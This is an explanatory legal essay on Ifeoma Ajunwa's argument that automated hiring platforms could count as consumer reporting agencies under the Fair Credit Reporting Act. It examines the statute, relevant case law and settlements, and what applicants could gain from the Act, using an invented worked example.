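# Ifeoma Ajunwa on applying the Fair Credit Reporting Act to automated hiring platforms

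## The Fair Credit Reporting Act and hiring software before 2020

Ifeoma Ajunwa is a law professor at Emory University, where, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, she founded the AI and Future of Work Program. In *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention*, Ajunwa (2020) proposed consumer protections that would give job applicants access to the information an automated hiring system used about them. She based these protections on the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a US statute of 1970. If the companies that score and rank applicants for employers count as consumer reporting agencies, the legal category that includes credit bureaus, applicants can see what those companies reported and dispute errors.

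### Why Congress passed the Act

Congress enacted the FCRA on 26 October 1970, and it took effect in April 1971. Its opening findings are mostly about banking. Congress found that banks depended on fair and accurate credit reporting, that an "elaborate mechanism" had developed for investigating people's creditworthiness, character and reputation, and that the agencies involved needed to act with fairness, impartiality and respect for privacy. The statement of purpose refers to employment in a single word, listing "personnel" information with credit and insurance information among the needs of commerce that agencies should meet fairly.

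Congress added some of the provisions that matter most to job applicants in 1996. The 1970 text gave an agency "a reasonable period of time" to investigate a disputed item, and Congress replaced this with a fixed deadline. The 1970 text also required a person injured by a willful violation to prove actual damages to recover anything beyond punitive damages and legal costs, and Congress added a minimum sum for such violations.

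### The two definitions

Whether a company has any duties under the Act depends on two definitions in section 1681a of the U.S. Code, each of which uses the term the other defines.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer report is a communication of information, in any form, by a consumer reporting agency. The information must bear on how good a credit risk a person is, or on the person's character, reputation, personal traits or "mode of living". Someone must also use the information, expect to use it, or have collected it, at least in part as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, employment or another purpose that the Act permits. "Employment purposes" covers hiring, promotion, reassignment and retention. The information therefore need not concern money or decide the outcome.

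A consumer reporting agency can be an individual, a corporation, a government body or almost any other entity. It must work for fees or dues, or as a nonprofit cooperative. It must regularly engage in "assembling or evaluating" information on consumers, though this can be a small part of its business, and it must do so to furnish consumer reports to third parties. It must also use some means of interstate commerce, as any business working over the internet does.

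Two of these phrases are important for hiring software. Because the definition says "assembling or evaluating," a company that only grades information gathered by others can still qualify. But an employer that scores its own applicants with its own software and shares the scores with nobody does not furnish a report, since the definition requires "third parties." Both definitions depend on what information passes, from whom to whom, and for what decision, so their circularity is less of a problem than it seems.

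Under the Act, a report that contains only the reporter's own transactions or experiences with the person is not a consumer report, and companies under common ownership can share such information among themselves. The Act also excludes recruiters' communications, but only those that would otherwise be "investigative" consumer reports, meaning reports drawn from personal interviews with the candidate's neighbours, friends or associates. Even then, the recruiter needs the candidate's consent both to collect the information and to pass it on, may not ask questions that equal opportunity law would forbid the employer to ask, and must disclose the substance of the file within five business days of a request.

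### Duties in a hiring decision

When an employer buys a consumer report on an applicant, the duties fall in roughly this order:

1. The employer tells the applicant in writing that it may obtain a report, in a document that contains nothing but that disclosure. The applicant authorises the report in writing.
2. The employer certifies to the agency that it has done this, that it will follow the rules on adverse action, and that it will not use the report in violation of equal employment opportunity law. Without the certification the agency may not furnish the report.
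3. The agency, in preparing the report, follows reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy".
4. Before taking any adverse action based even partly on the report, the employer gives the applicant a copy of it and a written description of the applicant's rights.
5. After the adverse action, the employer notifies the applicant, names the agency, and explains the rights to a free copy of the report and to dispute it.
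6. The agency discloses the applicant's file on request.
7. If the applicant disputes an item in the file, the agency reinvestigates it free of charge within 30 days.

The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* sets out the employer's duties before the decision. The employer must generally provide a copy of the report before taking an "adverse action", but the provision doesn't specify how many days before. Adverse actions include refusing to hire someone and any other employment decision that harms a current or prospective employee. The same duties generally apply when someone applies online. Congress allowed oral or electronic consent and a notice within three business days after the decision only for certain transport jobs, such as trucking, where the applicant and employer have dealt with each other solely at a distance.

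The accuracy rule, in the U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures*, requires an agency to follow reasonable procedures, so an agency that does so can still produce a wrong report without breaking the rule. An applicant who sues over an error has to show what was wrong with the procedures. Under the same provision, an agency cannot stop an employer from showing an applicant a report that contributed to their rejection, so a vendor that counted as an agency could not use a confidentiality clause to do so.

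Access to the file covers more than a single report, because the file includes all the information on the person that the agency has recorded and retained, however it stores it. The agency must also name its sources, with an exception for some interview-based reports, and identify everyone who obtained a report for employment purposes in the previous two years. A separate provision lets an unemployed person who intends to apply for work within 60 days get this disclosure free once in any 12 months. But the duty to disclose the file does not cover "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors relating to the consumer". If a business's main product is a score, that exception could exclude much of what an applicant would want to see.

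The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* sets a timetable for disputes. The agency has five business days to notify whoever supplied the disputed item. It has 30 days to reinvestigate, plus up to 15 more if the applicant sends relevant information during that time. It must correct or delete any item that it finds inaccurate or incomplete or cannot verify, and it must provide written results within five business days of finishing the reinvestigation. If the dispute remains unresolved, the applicant can add a brief statement to the file. After a deletion, the applicant can ask the agency to notify any employer that received the item within the previous two years. The agency may drop a dispute that it reasonably judges frivolous, but it must give its reasons.

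### Enforcement and damages

The Act's main federal enforcers are the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection generally, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010. Banking and securities regulators enforce the Act against the firms they supervise, and states can also sue. Applicants have a private right of action, so they can sue without waiting for a regulator.

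An applicant's remedy depends on whether the company broke the rule negligently or willfully. For a negligent violation, the applicant can recover actual damages. For a willful one, the U.S. Code's *Civil liability for willful noncompliance* provides either actual damages or a sum between $100 and $1,000, plus any punitive damages the court allows. In both cases, an applicant who wins can also recover costs and a reasonable attorney's fee. For a class of 10,000 applicants, the $100 to $1,000 award would total between $1 million and $10 million before any punitive damages, which gives a vendor that handles applications in bulk reason to care about its legal classification. The applicant must sue within two years of discovering the violation or five years of its occurrence, whichever period ends first.

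In 2003 Congress limited the private right of action by adding a paragraph to section 1681m of the U.S. Code that rules out private suits for "any failure by any person to comply with this section". That section requires employers to notify applicants after a rejection. The paragraph appears among rules about credit terms, so one can argue that Congress meant it to apply only to credit, but as worded, it means an applicant who never received the notice must rely on regulators. Applicants can still sue an employer for failing to give them a copy of the report before the decision, because that duty is in a different section.

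### What hiring platforms did with an application

Employers had a practical reason to automate hiring, since they had to screen out most applicants before interviews. According to figures that Ajunwa collected, an average of 59 people applied for each open position, and employers interviewed about 12 per cent of them. Ajunwa and Daniel Greene surveyed the top twenty private employers in the Fortune 500, most of them retailers, and found that people seeking retail jobs at these companies had to apply online, where an automated hiring platform sorted the applications first. Some employers bought or licensed a standard product, while others commissioned software to their own specification.

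The simplest platforms searched résumés for keywords and past experience. In 2016 Goldman Sachs began scanning the résumés of internship and junior analyst candidates for features it had already judged good signs of success at the bank. Other platforms generated new information about applicants. Some gave personality tests or asked about the length of the applicant's commute. HireVue, a video interview vendor, offered employers a tool that analysed facial expressions, vocal cues and word choice. Other products checked applicants' social media or estimated how likely a candidate was to accept an offer at a given salary. Ajunwa worried that these steps would form a closed loop, in which software chose who saw a job advertisement, sorted the people who answered it, evaluated those the employer hired, and fed the evaluations back into the criteria for the next advertisement.

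A machine-learning system adds a step that is hard to see from outside. Its developers give it examples, often the résumés of past applicants or successful employees, and it extracts the features that distinguish them. People still choose the examples and decide what counts as success. Amazon's engineers in Edinburgh built 500 such models, which recognised some 50,000 key terms in past candidates' résumés. Most of those résumés came from men, and within a year the engineers noticed that the system favoured men. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Another employer decided against using a résumé-screening tool after an audit it had commissioned found that the tool treated the name Jared and having played high-school lacrosse as the two factors most indicative of job performance.

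*Platforms at Work* (2019), by Ajunwa and Greene, uses 135 archival texts to trace the development of hiring platforms from 1990 to 2006. It combines critical discourse analysis, which examines how texts frame and justify a practice, with a critique of "affordances", the actions that a design makes easy or difficult for its users. Ajunwa and Greene found that one declared purpose of the platforms was to reduce the bias of the people doing the hiring by substituting a neutral technical process. But someone had to specify what a good match for the job looked like, and they concluded that this "algorithmic specification of 'fit' can itself become a vehicle for bias". Their plainest example came from Unicru, an early vendor whose manuals encouraged employers to "clone your best people" by identifying high-selling employees in their records. If an employer's existing sales force was mostly white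 or mostly male, the people hired this way probably would be too.

The evidence here consists of advertised features and vendors' rhetoric. It is good evidence of what vendors promised and what their products were designed to encourage, but it doesn't show how many applicants lost jobs as a result, or whether managers working without the software would have treated them better. The law professor Stephanie Bornstein, among others, has argued that well-designed algorithms can suppress stereotypes that affect human decisions. Ajunwa took no side on whether algorithms or people were more biased, a question she thought needed long-term studies across several industries. She argued that the law should make it possible to find and correct bias in either case.

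### Why applicants lacked evidence

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, lets a rejected applicant sue under two theories. Disparate treatment requires proof that the employer intended to discriminate, while disparate impact requires proof that a particular employment practice affected a protected group unequally, whether or not the employer intended it.

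Ajunwa thought automation made both discriminatory intent and discriminatory impact harder to prove. She drew on work by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst showing that an employer could hide deliberate discrimination behind the choice of data or variables, which she called "data-laundering". A system that leaves out race and sex can still have a discriminatory impact if it relies on neutral facts that correlate with them. A preference for unbroken employment, for instance, counts against women who left work to care for children. To show the effect, an applicant needs to know which criteria the system applied and how other people fared under them, but a rejection doesn't include this information. Vendors could protect their systems as trade secrets, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 exposed outsiders to liability if they reverse-engineered protected software. Ajunwa also cited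 the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who had observed that enforcement agencies must be able to detect discrimination before they can prove it, and that complex algorithms trained on already unequal data make this increasingly hard.

She also thought that plaintiffs with little evidence would do badly in court. Kevin Clermont and Stewart Schwab had found that plaintiffs in employment discrimination cases won less often than other plaintiffs, both before and at trial, and had more trouble defending their victories on appeal. Wendy Parker studied 659 cases alleging racial discrimination at work and concluded that judges tended to assume such claims had no merit. This research covers discrimination suits in general rather than those about software, but a challenge to a hiring platform would go before the same courts.

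In discussing Amazon, Ajunwa acknowledged that automation had one advantage for a potential plaintiff, because it put the disparity into concrete numbers. But rejected applicants did not have those numbers. Amazon's own engineers noticed the preference for men, and the lacrosse pattern came to light because a prospective customer asked for an audit.

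## Ajunwa's 2020 argument that hiring platforms are consumer reporting agencies

In the closing part of her 2020 article, Ajunwa proposed that the law treat a job applicant as a consumer and the company that screens applications as a consumer reporting agency. She wrote only that the Fair Credit Reporting Act "could potentially be leveraged" when an employer relies on an outside screener or on hiring software. She accepted that the Act would not directly hold employers accountable for using information in a discriminatory way, but she wanted to use it to obtain disclosure of information that applicants lacked, which could help them build a discrimination claim.

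The source Ajunwa cited for the idea was *People Analytics and the Regulation of Information* (2016), by Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University, and Erika Hanson. Kim and Hanson had concluded that companies selling software to screen applicants were likely to count as consumer reporting agencies, but they thought this would do little to protect applicants from unfair algorithms. Ajunwa said little about that doubt.

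### The steps of the argument

The U.S. Code defines a consumer as "an individual", so a job applicant can count as one and have rights under the Act without having bought or borrowed anything.

Ajunwa then argued that the Act had come to cover more than the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. She pointed to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's list of consumer reporting companies, and to firms such as Checkr, HireRight and First Advantage, which sell employers criminal record checks, drug tests and similar services. Kim and Hanson counted nearly 45 companies besides the three bureaus on the 2016 version of the list. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told businesses in *When is an employment background screening company a “consumer reporting agency”?* that a company may be an agency if it gives employers information about people for hiring decisions, even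 if it doesn't consider itself one.

Background screeners mostly report facts about a person's past, such as convictions and previous jobs. Ajunwa needed to show that the Act also covers companies that work mainly from the application itself. She relied on the word "evaluating" in the Act's definition of a consumer reporting agency. She argued that companies selling application-screening software regularly process and evaluate "other information on consumers" so that they can report to employers. She made this argument in one sentence and did not address whether the vendor or the employer does the evaluating when the employer runs the vendor's software.

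The Act does not cover software that an employer builds and runs for itself, but Kim and Hanson noted that it may apply when an employer hires an outside company to analyse data about the employer's workers.

### Monster and Paycor

To show that hiring platforms produce consumer reports, Ajunwa used two companies' descriptions of their own services. Monster runs a job board on which people post résumés and employers pay to advertise jobs. Its terms of service allowed it to collect information about users from publicly available websites and use it to create or add to profiles of them. A sixty-day advertisement cost $399 and included 20 recommended résumés, which Monster selected according to the qualifications in the advertisement. Ajunwa concluded that Monster had "reasonable control over the information it releases" and could therefore be producing consumer reports. She relied most on its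 right to add information it found online.

Control isn't part of either definition, so it matters only as a sign that Monster assembles or evaluates information. The material from other websites is better evidence, because by adding it Monster would be charging employers for information that applicants had not given it, for use in hiring decisions. According to Kim and Hanson, the FTC believed that the Act applied to reports drawn from social media, and Spokeo, which sold profiles compiled partly from such sources, agreed in 2012 to pay $800,000 to settle an FTC case. But Monster's terms of service show only what it reserved the right to do, and Ajunwa did not show that it actually added web information to the profiles it sent to employers.

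Paycor sold recruiting software that read résumés and sorted their contents into the fields of a standard candidate profile. The company also gave employers access to background checks by other companies and, in Ajunwa's account, oversaw the process and relayed the results. She considered this more "hands-on" than Monster's service and thought applicants had even less control over what Paycor collected and reported. In her view, Paycor changed the nature of the résumés by turning them into standardised profiles, and contributed enough to the final reports that they were legally attributable to the company.

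Paycor's two services, background checks and résumé parsing, raise different problems. A background check that an employer buys from a screening company is an ordinary consumer report, so the only question is whether Paycor counts as an agency alongside the company that ran the check. Ajunwa could have cited the Act's category of "reseller", an agency that assembles and merges information from other agencies' databases without keeping a database of its own for producing new reports. A company can therefore be an agency even if all its information comes from other agencies. If Paycor only put the employer in touch with a background checker, it would assemble nothing and the argument would fail. Résumé parsing is the weaker example, because a parser moves an applicant's own statements into boxes, and the applicant sent those statements for the employer to read.

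Neither company, as Ajunwa describes it, scores applicants. A company that did would fit the word "evaluating" better than a résumé parser does.

### Disclaimers and accuracy

A vendor might try to avoid the Act by declaring that it is not a consumer reporting agency. In response, Ajunwa cited a 2013 FTC case against Filiquarian Publishing, which sold 99-cent phone apps for searching criminal records. Filiquarian stated that its reports were not for employment screening and did not comply with the FCRA, but the FTC charged it under the Act anyway. The FTC alleged that Filiquarian and a related company, which supplied the records, had no reasonable procedures for checking who their users were and why they wanted the information, had no procedures for ensuring accuracy, and had not sent notices that the Act required.

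Ajunwa wrote that the FTC had "held" that saying you're not an agency isn't enough. She was quoting the title of a staff blog post, the FTC's *Background screening reports and the FCRA* (2013). The FTC's case against Filiquarian ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on whether the company was an agency. Filiquarian had also undermined its own disclaimer with an advertisement that began "Are you hiring somebody" and recommended the Texas version of its app.

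The second point makes little difference for hiring platforms, because they also advertise to employers and can hardly deny that they expect employers to use their screening results in hiring. But Filiquarian sold criminal records, so the settlement is a poor guide to whether the Act covers a company that ranks résumés.

Ajunwa cited *Thompson v. San Antonio Retail Merchants Association* to show what a platform would face if the Act covered it. The association's computer system had automatically captured the wrong social security number for a man named Thompson, and the association reported the bad credit history of another man with the same name. In 1982, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit found the association negligent. Kim and Hanson explain that the accuracy rule requires the care of "a reasonably prudent person", and that the association had let a program add information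 to a file without adequate checks that it belonged to the right person.

The association was already a credit reporting agency, so *Thompson* doesn't help decide whether hiring platforms are agencies. The case would apply naturally to a platform that builds profiles from the web, since software that adds one John Smith's history to another John Smith's profile makes the same kind of mistake. It fits a score less well, because a score can be a poor prediction even if every fact behind it is right.

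### Kim and Hanson's doubts

Kim and Hanson based their view of software vendors on *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae*, a 2016 decision by a federal trial court in Arizona. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from lenders, licensed them a program called Desktop Underwriter. The program combined the borrower details a lender entered with credit bureau data and reported whether the loan would be eligible for Fannie Mae to buy. The plaintiffs sued because the program had wrongly reported a foreclosure on their home. The court held that Fannie Mae was evaluating consumer information through its own algorithm, even though the lender operated the software, because the lender could not have produced the result manually. It also held that the program gave lenders new information about borrowers, so its purpose was to furnish a consumer report. Kim and Hanson reasoned that a vendor whose software rates job applicants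 is in much the same position, even if the employer enters the data and makes the final decision.

This argument is fuller than Ajunwa's, but the ruling it relied on was later reversed. Kim and Hanson noted that two other trial courts had ruled in Fannie Mae's favour on the same question. In *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), the Ninth Circuit reversed the Arizona judgment and held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency. The National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2019), complained that three federal appeals courts had been reluctant that year to apply the Act as broadly as Congress wrote it. Ajunwa's discussion of the Act, published the following year, doesn't mention the reversal. *Zabriskie* concerned mortgages, so it did not rule out her theory for hiring, but a vendor could now cite an appeals court in its defence.

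Kim and Hanson expected little from the Act, even on a broad reading, because nearly all its rules are procedural. If a data broker or employer makes the right disclosures, very little limits what it may collect, and nothing stops an employer from relying on a profile irrationally. Kim and Hanson found no mechanism in the Act for challenging an employer that breaks its promise not to use a report to discriminate. Applicants also often recover only small sums. When Wells Fargo settled a class action under the Act for $12 million, 5,840 people received $75 each and another 229,393 shared what remained after expenses and lawyers' fees. Kim and Hanson called the Act's procedural model "clearly inapt in the era of big data" and thought policymakers would have to consider limits on the tools themselves.

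Ajunwa partly avoids this criticism because she wanted to use the Act's procedures to gather evidence for a Title VII claim. Kim and Hanson also expected discrimination law to be the main legal tool. They acknowledged that the Act could help people learn what information a company had reported about them, but did not explore using that information as evidence.

### Responsibility for employers' decisions

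Ajunwa raised an objection to her own argument, drawn from work on robotics. In "Open Robotics" (2011), the law professor Ryan Calo argued that manufacturers of open robotics platforms should not be responsible for what users do with them, just as gun manufacturers ultimately aren't responsible for what buyers do with guns. Ajunwa noted that a hiring platform vendor could likewise argue that it only makes a tool, and that the employer who buys the tool is responsible for the resulting rejections.

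Ajunwa replied that the makers of hiring platforms have much more control. They can create features that enable discrimination, and their platforms largely determine how an application is captured, analysed and presented to the employer. For example, an employer that reads only the 20 résumés Monster recommends has left most of the selection to Monster.

A vendor could be right that the employer made the decision and still have duties under the Act. The Act regulates an agency's own work, including its accuracy, disclosures and handling of disputes, and doesn't hold the agency responsible for the employer's decision. An employer that rejects someone because of a report must even tell that person that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give specific reasons for it. Ajunwa's point about control is more useful against a vendor that denies evaluating applicants at all.

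### Information that applicants supply themselves

Ajunwa's argument faces a harder problem because much of the information a hiring platform handles comes from the applicant. A vendor could therefore try to invoke the Act's exclusion for reports "solely as to transactions or experiences" with the person reported on. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied partly on this exclusion in *Sweet et al v. Linkedin Corporation* (2015), when it rejected a claim about a recruiting tool. Ajunwa doesn't address the case in making this argument.

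Tracee Sweet had applied for a hospitality job through LinkedIn, the professional networking site. After an interview the employer told her it would hire her, then changed its mind because it had checked some references. She had not supplied any. She and three other job seekers blamed LinkedIn's Reference Search. This let a paying subscriber look up a member and see the member's current and past employers, along with people in the subscriber's own network who might have worked at the same company at the same time. LinkedIn did not tell members when someone ran a search on them. Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal dismissed their complaint for four reasons:

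1. Members' employment histories fell under the exclusion, because the members had given them to LinkedIn themselves for publication.
2. LinkedIn was not acting as a consumer reporting agency when it published these histories. It gathered them to "carry out consumers' information-sharing objectives".
3. The list of possible references did not bear on the applicant's character or mode of living, because it was information about other people, whom the applicant might never have known.
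4. Employers used the results to find people to ask about an applicant, and did not judge the applicant on the results themselves. A telephone directory doesn't become a consumer report because an employer uses it to call a candidate's colleagues.

The third and fourth reasons would not help most hiring platforms, because a profile or score is about the applicant and vendors sell it as a way to choose among applicants. Some of the authorities that Grewal distinguished would support Ajunwa's argument. FTC staff had written that a person's employment history "unquestionably bears on" character and reputation, and a federal court in New York had decided in 2014 that a report labelling someone "high risk" conveyed the kind of information the Act covers.

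The first two reasons are a greater threat to her argument. People send their résumés to a hiring platform so that employers will see them, much as LinkedIn members publish their profiles. On Grewal's reasoning, a company that only parses résumés and passes them on is probably not an agency. His reading of the exclusion is open to doubt, however. FTC staff had advised that a bank is not reporting its own experience with customers when it passes on what they wrote in loan applications about their dealings with other businesses. A job history on LinkedIn similarly describes the member's dealings with former employers. Grewal answered that the bank's customers had not supplied the information for the bank to share, but the wording of the exclusion contains no such test.

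Because of the word "solely," some of Ajunwa's examples could fall outside the exclusion even as Grewal read it. If Monster adds information from other websites to a profile, or Paycor passes on a background check, the report contains second-hand information about the applicant and is not excluded. Grewal also contrasted LinkedIn with Spokeo, because nothing in an earlier case against Spokeo indicated that the plaintiff had volunteered the information in Spokeo's reports.

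Scores are harder to classify. A vendor that gives an applicant a personality test or records a video interview could argue that it is reporting only its own experience with that person. It could cite *Salazar v. Golden State Warriors* (2000), which Grewal discussed. In that case, a court applied the exclusion to a private investigator's report that an employee used drugs. The applicant could answer that a score usually depends on comparison with other people's data, so it isn't "solely" about the vendor's dealings with the applicant. A commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, *LinkedIn's "Reference Search" Service Doesn't Violate Fair Credit Reporting Act*, noted that the LinkedIn ruling did not resolve whether providing a score is legal. It also suggested that the Act might have applied differently if LinkedIn had questioned the references itself and passed on their answers.

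Grewal's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it addressed only what the plaintiffs had alleged. He gave them a chance to file an amended complaint, as the law firm Mintz noted in *LinkedIn’s “Reference Searches” Function Is Not a Consumer Report*.

### Lawsuits over profiles compiled from the web

Two other lawsuits came closer to Ajunwa's Monster example. One was against TalentBin, a company Monster acquired in 2014, which searched the internet for information about people and sold recruiters profiles that ranked their skills. According to Courthouse News, Eric Halvorson alleged that TalentBin had made a profile of him without his consent, got his current job wrong and left out his college degree. Another plaintiff, Peter Dallman, alleged that the company had refused to give him his profile. TalentBin denied that it was a consumer reporting agency, but Top Class Actions reported that it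 agreed to pay $1.15 million to avoid the expense and uncertainty of litigation. The settlement received preliminary approval in January 2017.

The job site Dice faced a similar claim over Open Web, a service that compiled profiles from social media and other sites and sold them to recruiters and employers. In a tentative ruling in *Ian Douglas vs. DHI Group, Inc., and Dice Inc* (2019), the Superior Court of California, County of Santa Clara, approved a $1 million settlement that also required changes to business practices. Of the 20,290 people on the class list, 1,722 had submitted claims, and each stood to receive about $330.

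Several years before Ajunwa published her article, these settlements showed that the theory could cost a company money. They did not decide whether a company that sells such profiles is a consumer reporting agency, so a later plaintiff could not cite them as precedent on that question.

### The exclusion for recruiters

The Act's exclusion for recruiters would probably not protect hiring platforms, because it covers only reports based on interviews with people who know the applicant. Processing résumés with software involves no interviews, and a video interview is with the applicant rather than an acquaintance. A service that interviewed former colleagues for references might qualify if it also regularly recruited for employers and met the rules on consent.

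Ajunwa misread part of this exclusion. She wrote that "creditors or employers" must disclose to a person, within five business days of a request, the nature and substance of all the information in that person's file. The disclosure language she quoted comes from section 1681a(o) of the U.S. Code, where the five-day disclosure is one of the conditions a recruiter must meet for the exclusion to apply. That condition binds the person who makes the communication and creates no general right against employers or creditors. The mistake doesn't defeat her proposal, because an applicant could rely instead on section 1681g, which gives a general right to see an agency's file, though it has no five-day deadline and contains the exception for risk scores and predictors.

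## What applicants would gain, and the place of the proposal in Ajunwa's programme, 2021 to 2023

In May 2023 Ajunwa presented the idea to a wider audience in a WIRED essay. She asked the FTC to let job applicants sue under the FCRA, tell them about their rights, and build a website where they could request and correct reports about themselves. She also asked the FTC to regulate vendors' marketing claims, in a passage the Berkman Klein Center quoted.

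Applicants already have some of what the proposal would give them. Congress gave them a private right of action, so they don't need the FTC's permission to sue. They probably can't sue over a missing notice after a rejection. Congress created that exception, so the FTC can't remove it. Employers must also give applicants a written description of their rights before rejecting them because of a consumer report. Under the U.S. Code, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, not the FTC, prescribes that description. The essay's phrase "economic decision" doesn't come from the Act's definition of a consumer report, but this doesn't weaken Ajunwa's argument, because the definition covers employment.

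The website would be more useful, because a rejected applicant often doesn't know which vendor scored her, and a central site could save her from having to find out. The three national credit bureaus already run a joint site for credit reports. But a hiring vendor that denies being a consumer reporting agency has no reason to join one, so the website also depends on the argument for classifying vendors as such agencies.

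Applicants who sue in federal court must also show a concrete injury, and Ajunwa described this requirement inconsistently. In *Spokeo v. Robins*, a man sued the people-search company Spokeo over a profile that gave false information about him. Ajunwa wrote in 2020 that the Supreme Court had found a concrete injury to his job prospects. A year later, in *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems*, Ajunwa (2021) wrote that such a person might not be able to show one. The later account is closer to the 2016 ruling, in which the Court said that a bare procedural violation isn't enough and sent the case back to the appeals court without deciding whether the injury was concrete. An applicant who lost a job over a wrong score could probably meet this test, but one who received a defective form and got the job anyway might not.

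### A worked example

In an invented example, Laura worked in a hardware shop from March 2016 to March 2022. A hiring platform misreads the start date as March 2021, credits her with one year of experience instead of six, and scores her 2 out of 5. The employer reads only applications that score 3 or more. Assume that the platform's vendor is a consumer reporting agency and that the score is part of a consumer report.

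| Day | What happens | What Laura gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | She authorises a report and applies | Notice that the employer may obtain a report |
| 3 | The employer sends her the report and a description of her rights | Her score, and the wrong dates if the vendor included them |
| 10 | The employer rejects her and sends a notice | The vendor's name, and 60 days to request a free copy |
| 20 | The vendor discloses her file | The wrong dates, but perhaps not the score |
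| 21 | She disputes the dates | A free reinvestigation |
| 51 | The vendor reaches its deadline (day 66 if she sends more information) | Corrected dates |
| 58 | The vendor must have sent written results by about now (day 73 after an extension) | Confirmation, and a basis for asking the vendor to tell the employer |

The Act gives applicants 60 days to request a free copy, and the U.S. Code requires the post-rejection notice to mention this period. The Act also sets the deadlines in the last two rows. The other intervals are made up.

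The copy on day 3 is probably the most valuable item, because only it shows Laura the report before the decision. It also has to include any score the vendor reported, even though the vendor could try to withhold that score from her file as a "predictor". But if the vendor sent the employer only the number 2, Laura learns that she did badly and has to wait for the file to find out why.

Her best option is to write to the employer on day 4 and point out the mistake. The Act doesn't require the employer to listen, or to keep the job open while the vendor investigates. If she sent the vendor a formal dispute that same day, the vendor would have until day 34 to finish, more than three weeks after her rejection.

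Many employers would have to change how they screen, because software that discards every application scoring below 3 as soon as it arrives leaves no time to send applicants a copy of their report first. On the averages Ajunwa collected, an employer would reject about 52 of the 59 applicants for each job before the interviews. If a score contributed to each of those rejections, the employer would owe all 52 people a copy.

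It is less clear that the vendor must also calculate a new score after correcting the dates. Laura could argue that a score based on a wrong date is itself inaccurate. But even if her score rises to 4, the employer has no duty to reopen a job it has filled. She benefits mainly when she next applies through the same platform, which would otherwise repeat the mistake. She might also recover damages if careless procedures caused the error, as they did in *Thompson*.

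### Problems that correction leaves in place

If the platform had instead read Laura's dates correctly and marked her down for spending two years caring for a child, she would have nothing to dispute, because every fact in her file would be right.

Ajunwa's favourite example has the same difficulty. In *Testimony of Dr. Ifeoma Ajunwa*, given in January 2023 to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, she returned to the résumé tool that favoured people named Jared who had played high-school lacrosse. Drawing on her book *The Quantified Worker* (2023), she explained that most people named Jared are white men, and that lacrosse is an expensive sport found mainly at well-funded schools in affluent, mostly white neighbourhoods. The tool could reject an applicant whose file recorded her name and sports accurately.

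For this problem Ajunwa turned to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines let an employer validate a test by showing that its scores predict job performance, that it samples important parts of the work, or that it measures a trait the job requires. Ajunwa asked the EEOC to announce that they cover the variables in hiring algorithms. Laura's employer might then have to show that an unbroken work history matters for the job. The guidelines aren't binding law, though courts have given them weight, and they generally require validation only after someone has shown that a procedure has an adverse impact on a protected group.

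The FCRA would do even less for people who never manage to apply. *An Auditing Imperative* opens with a woman who can work only from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays. When she enters those hours for a retail job, the website returns an error and blocks her from continuing. A 53-year-old man finds that the menu for his graduation year goes back only to 2000. Ajunwa told the EEOC that she and a co-author had met a similar obstacle in a field experiment, when a major retailer's platform required unlimited availability even for a part-time position. She said most platforms keep no record of such failed attempts. If an applicant gives up at this stage, no one sends the employer a report on her, so the rights to a copy and a correction never arise.

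Laura would also have no rights under the Act if the employer's own in-house software had misread the date and cost her the job.

### Using the file as evidence

The Act can't directly make an employer liable for using information in a discriminatory way, so Ajunwa wanted applicants to use it to find evidence of discrimination. She thought an applicant might discover that an employer had received information revealing the applicant's race or another protected characteristic, or even establish a pattern in the information the employer received about a protected group.

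One case that Ajunwa discussed in 2021 suggests how much access to a vendor's report would help applicants. Alireza Vazirabadi had told Denver Health, in an online application, that he was over 40 and spoke Farsi. The hospital filled the two jobs he wanted with people aged 34 and 28. In 2018 a federal court rejected his claims of age and national-origin discrimination because he had based them "solely on conjecture". If an outside vendor had handled his application, a copy of its report could have shown whether those answers reached the people who made the decision.

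Warren Gladden, who is Black, sued NASA over a résumé-scoring system called Resumix. NASA testified that the system ignored race, sex and age, and in 2011 the court dismissed his case for lack of evidence. Seeing his own file would have done little to help him rebut that testimony, because it wouldn't have shown how other applicants scored.

Under the EEOC's rule of thumb for disparate impact, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If 200 men and 200 women apply for a job and the platform passes 100 of the men and 70 of the women, the rates are 50 per cent and 35 per cent. The women's rate is 0.7 times the men's, which is below the 0.8 threshold. Laura's file covers only one of those 400 people, so it can't show either pass rate. A lawyer could collect files from other applicants, but those who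 come forward will mostly be people the platform rejected, so the files would be a poor basis for estimating the rates.

A disparate impact plaintiff generally has to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity, and a file that shows a score and the vendor's name can still help her begin to do so. Her lawyer can then ask the court to order the employer to produce the remaining data. I expect this to be the Act's main, though modest, contribution to a discrimination claim.

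### Audits and the Fair Automated Hiring Mark

Ajunwa's other remedies address many of these gaps, though she rarely connected them to the FCRA. *An Auditing Imperative* does not name the Act in its argument, though a footnote cites *Thompson* and *Spokeo* on inaccurate profiles. Her January 2023 testimony does not mention it either. The Regulatory Review's *Combatting Discrimination in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), published in the same month as the WIRED essay, summarised her programme as mandatory self-audits and certification.

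The law professor Pauline Kim had argued that the law permits employers to audit their algorithms for discrimination, and Ajunwa went further by arguing that antidiscrimination law requires them to. She relied on scholars such as Richard Thompson Ford, who thinks employers owe a duty of care to avoid decisions that undermine equality. On this view, an audit mandate adds no new burden because it only spells out how employers meet an existing duty. Ajunwa acknowledged that the law had left this duty largely undefined, so her proposal would probably need legislation before many employers complied.

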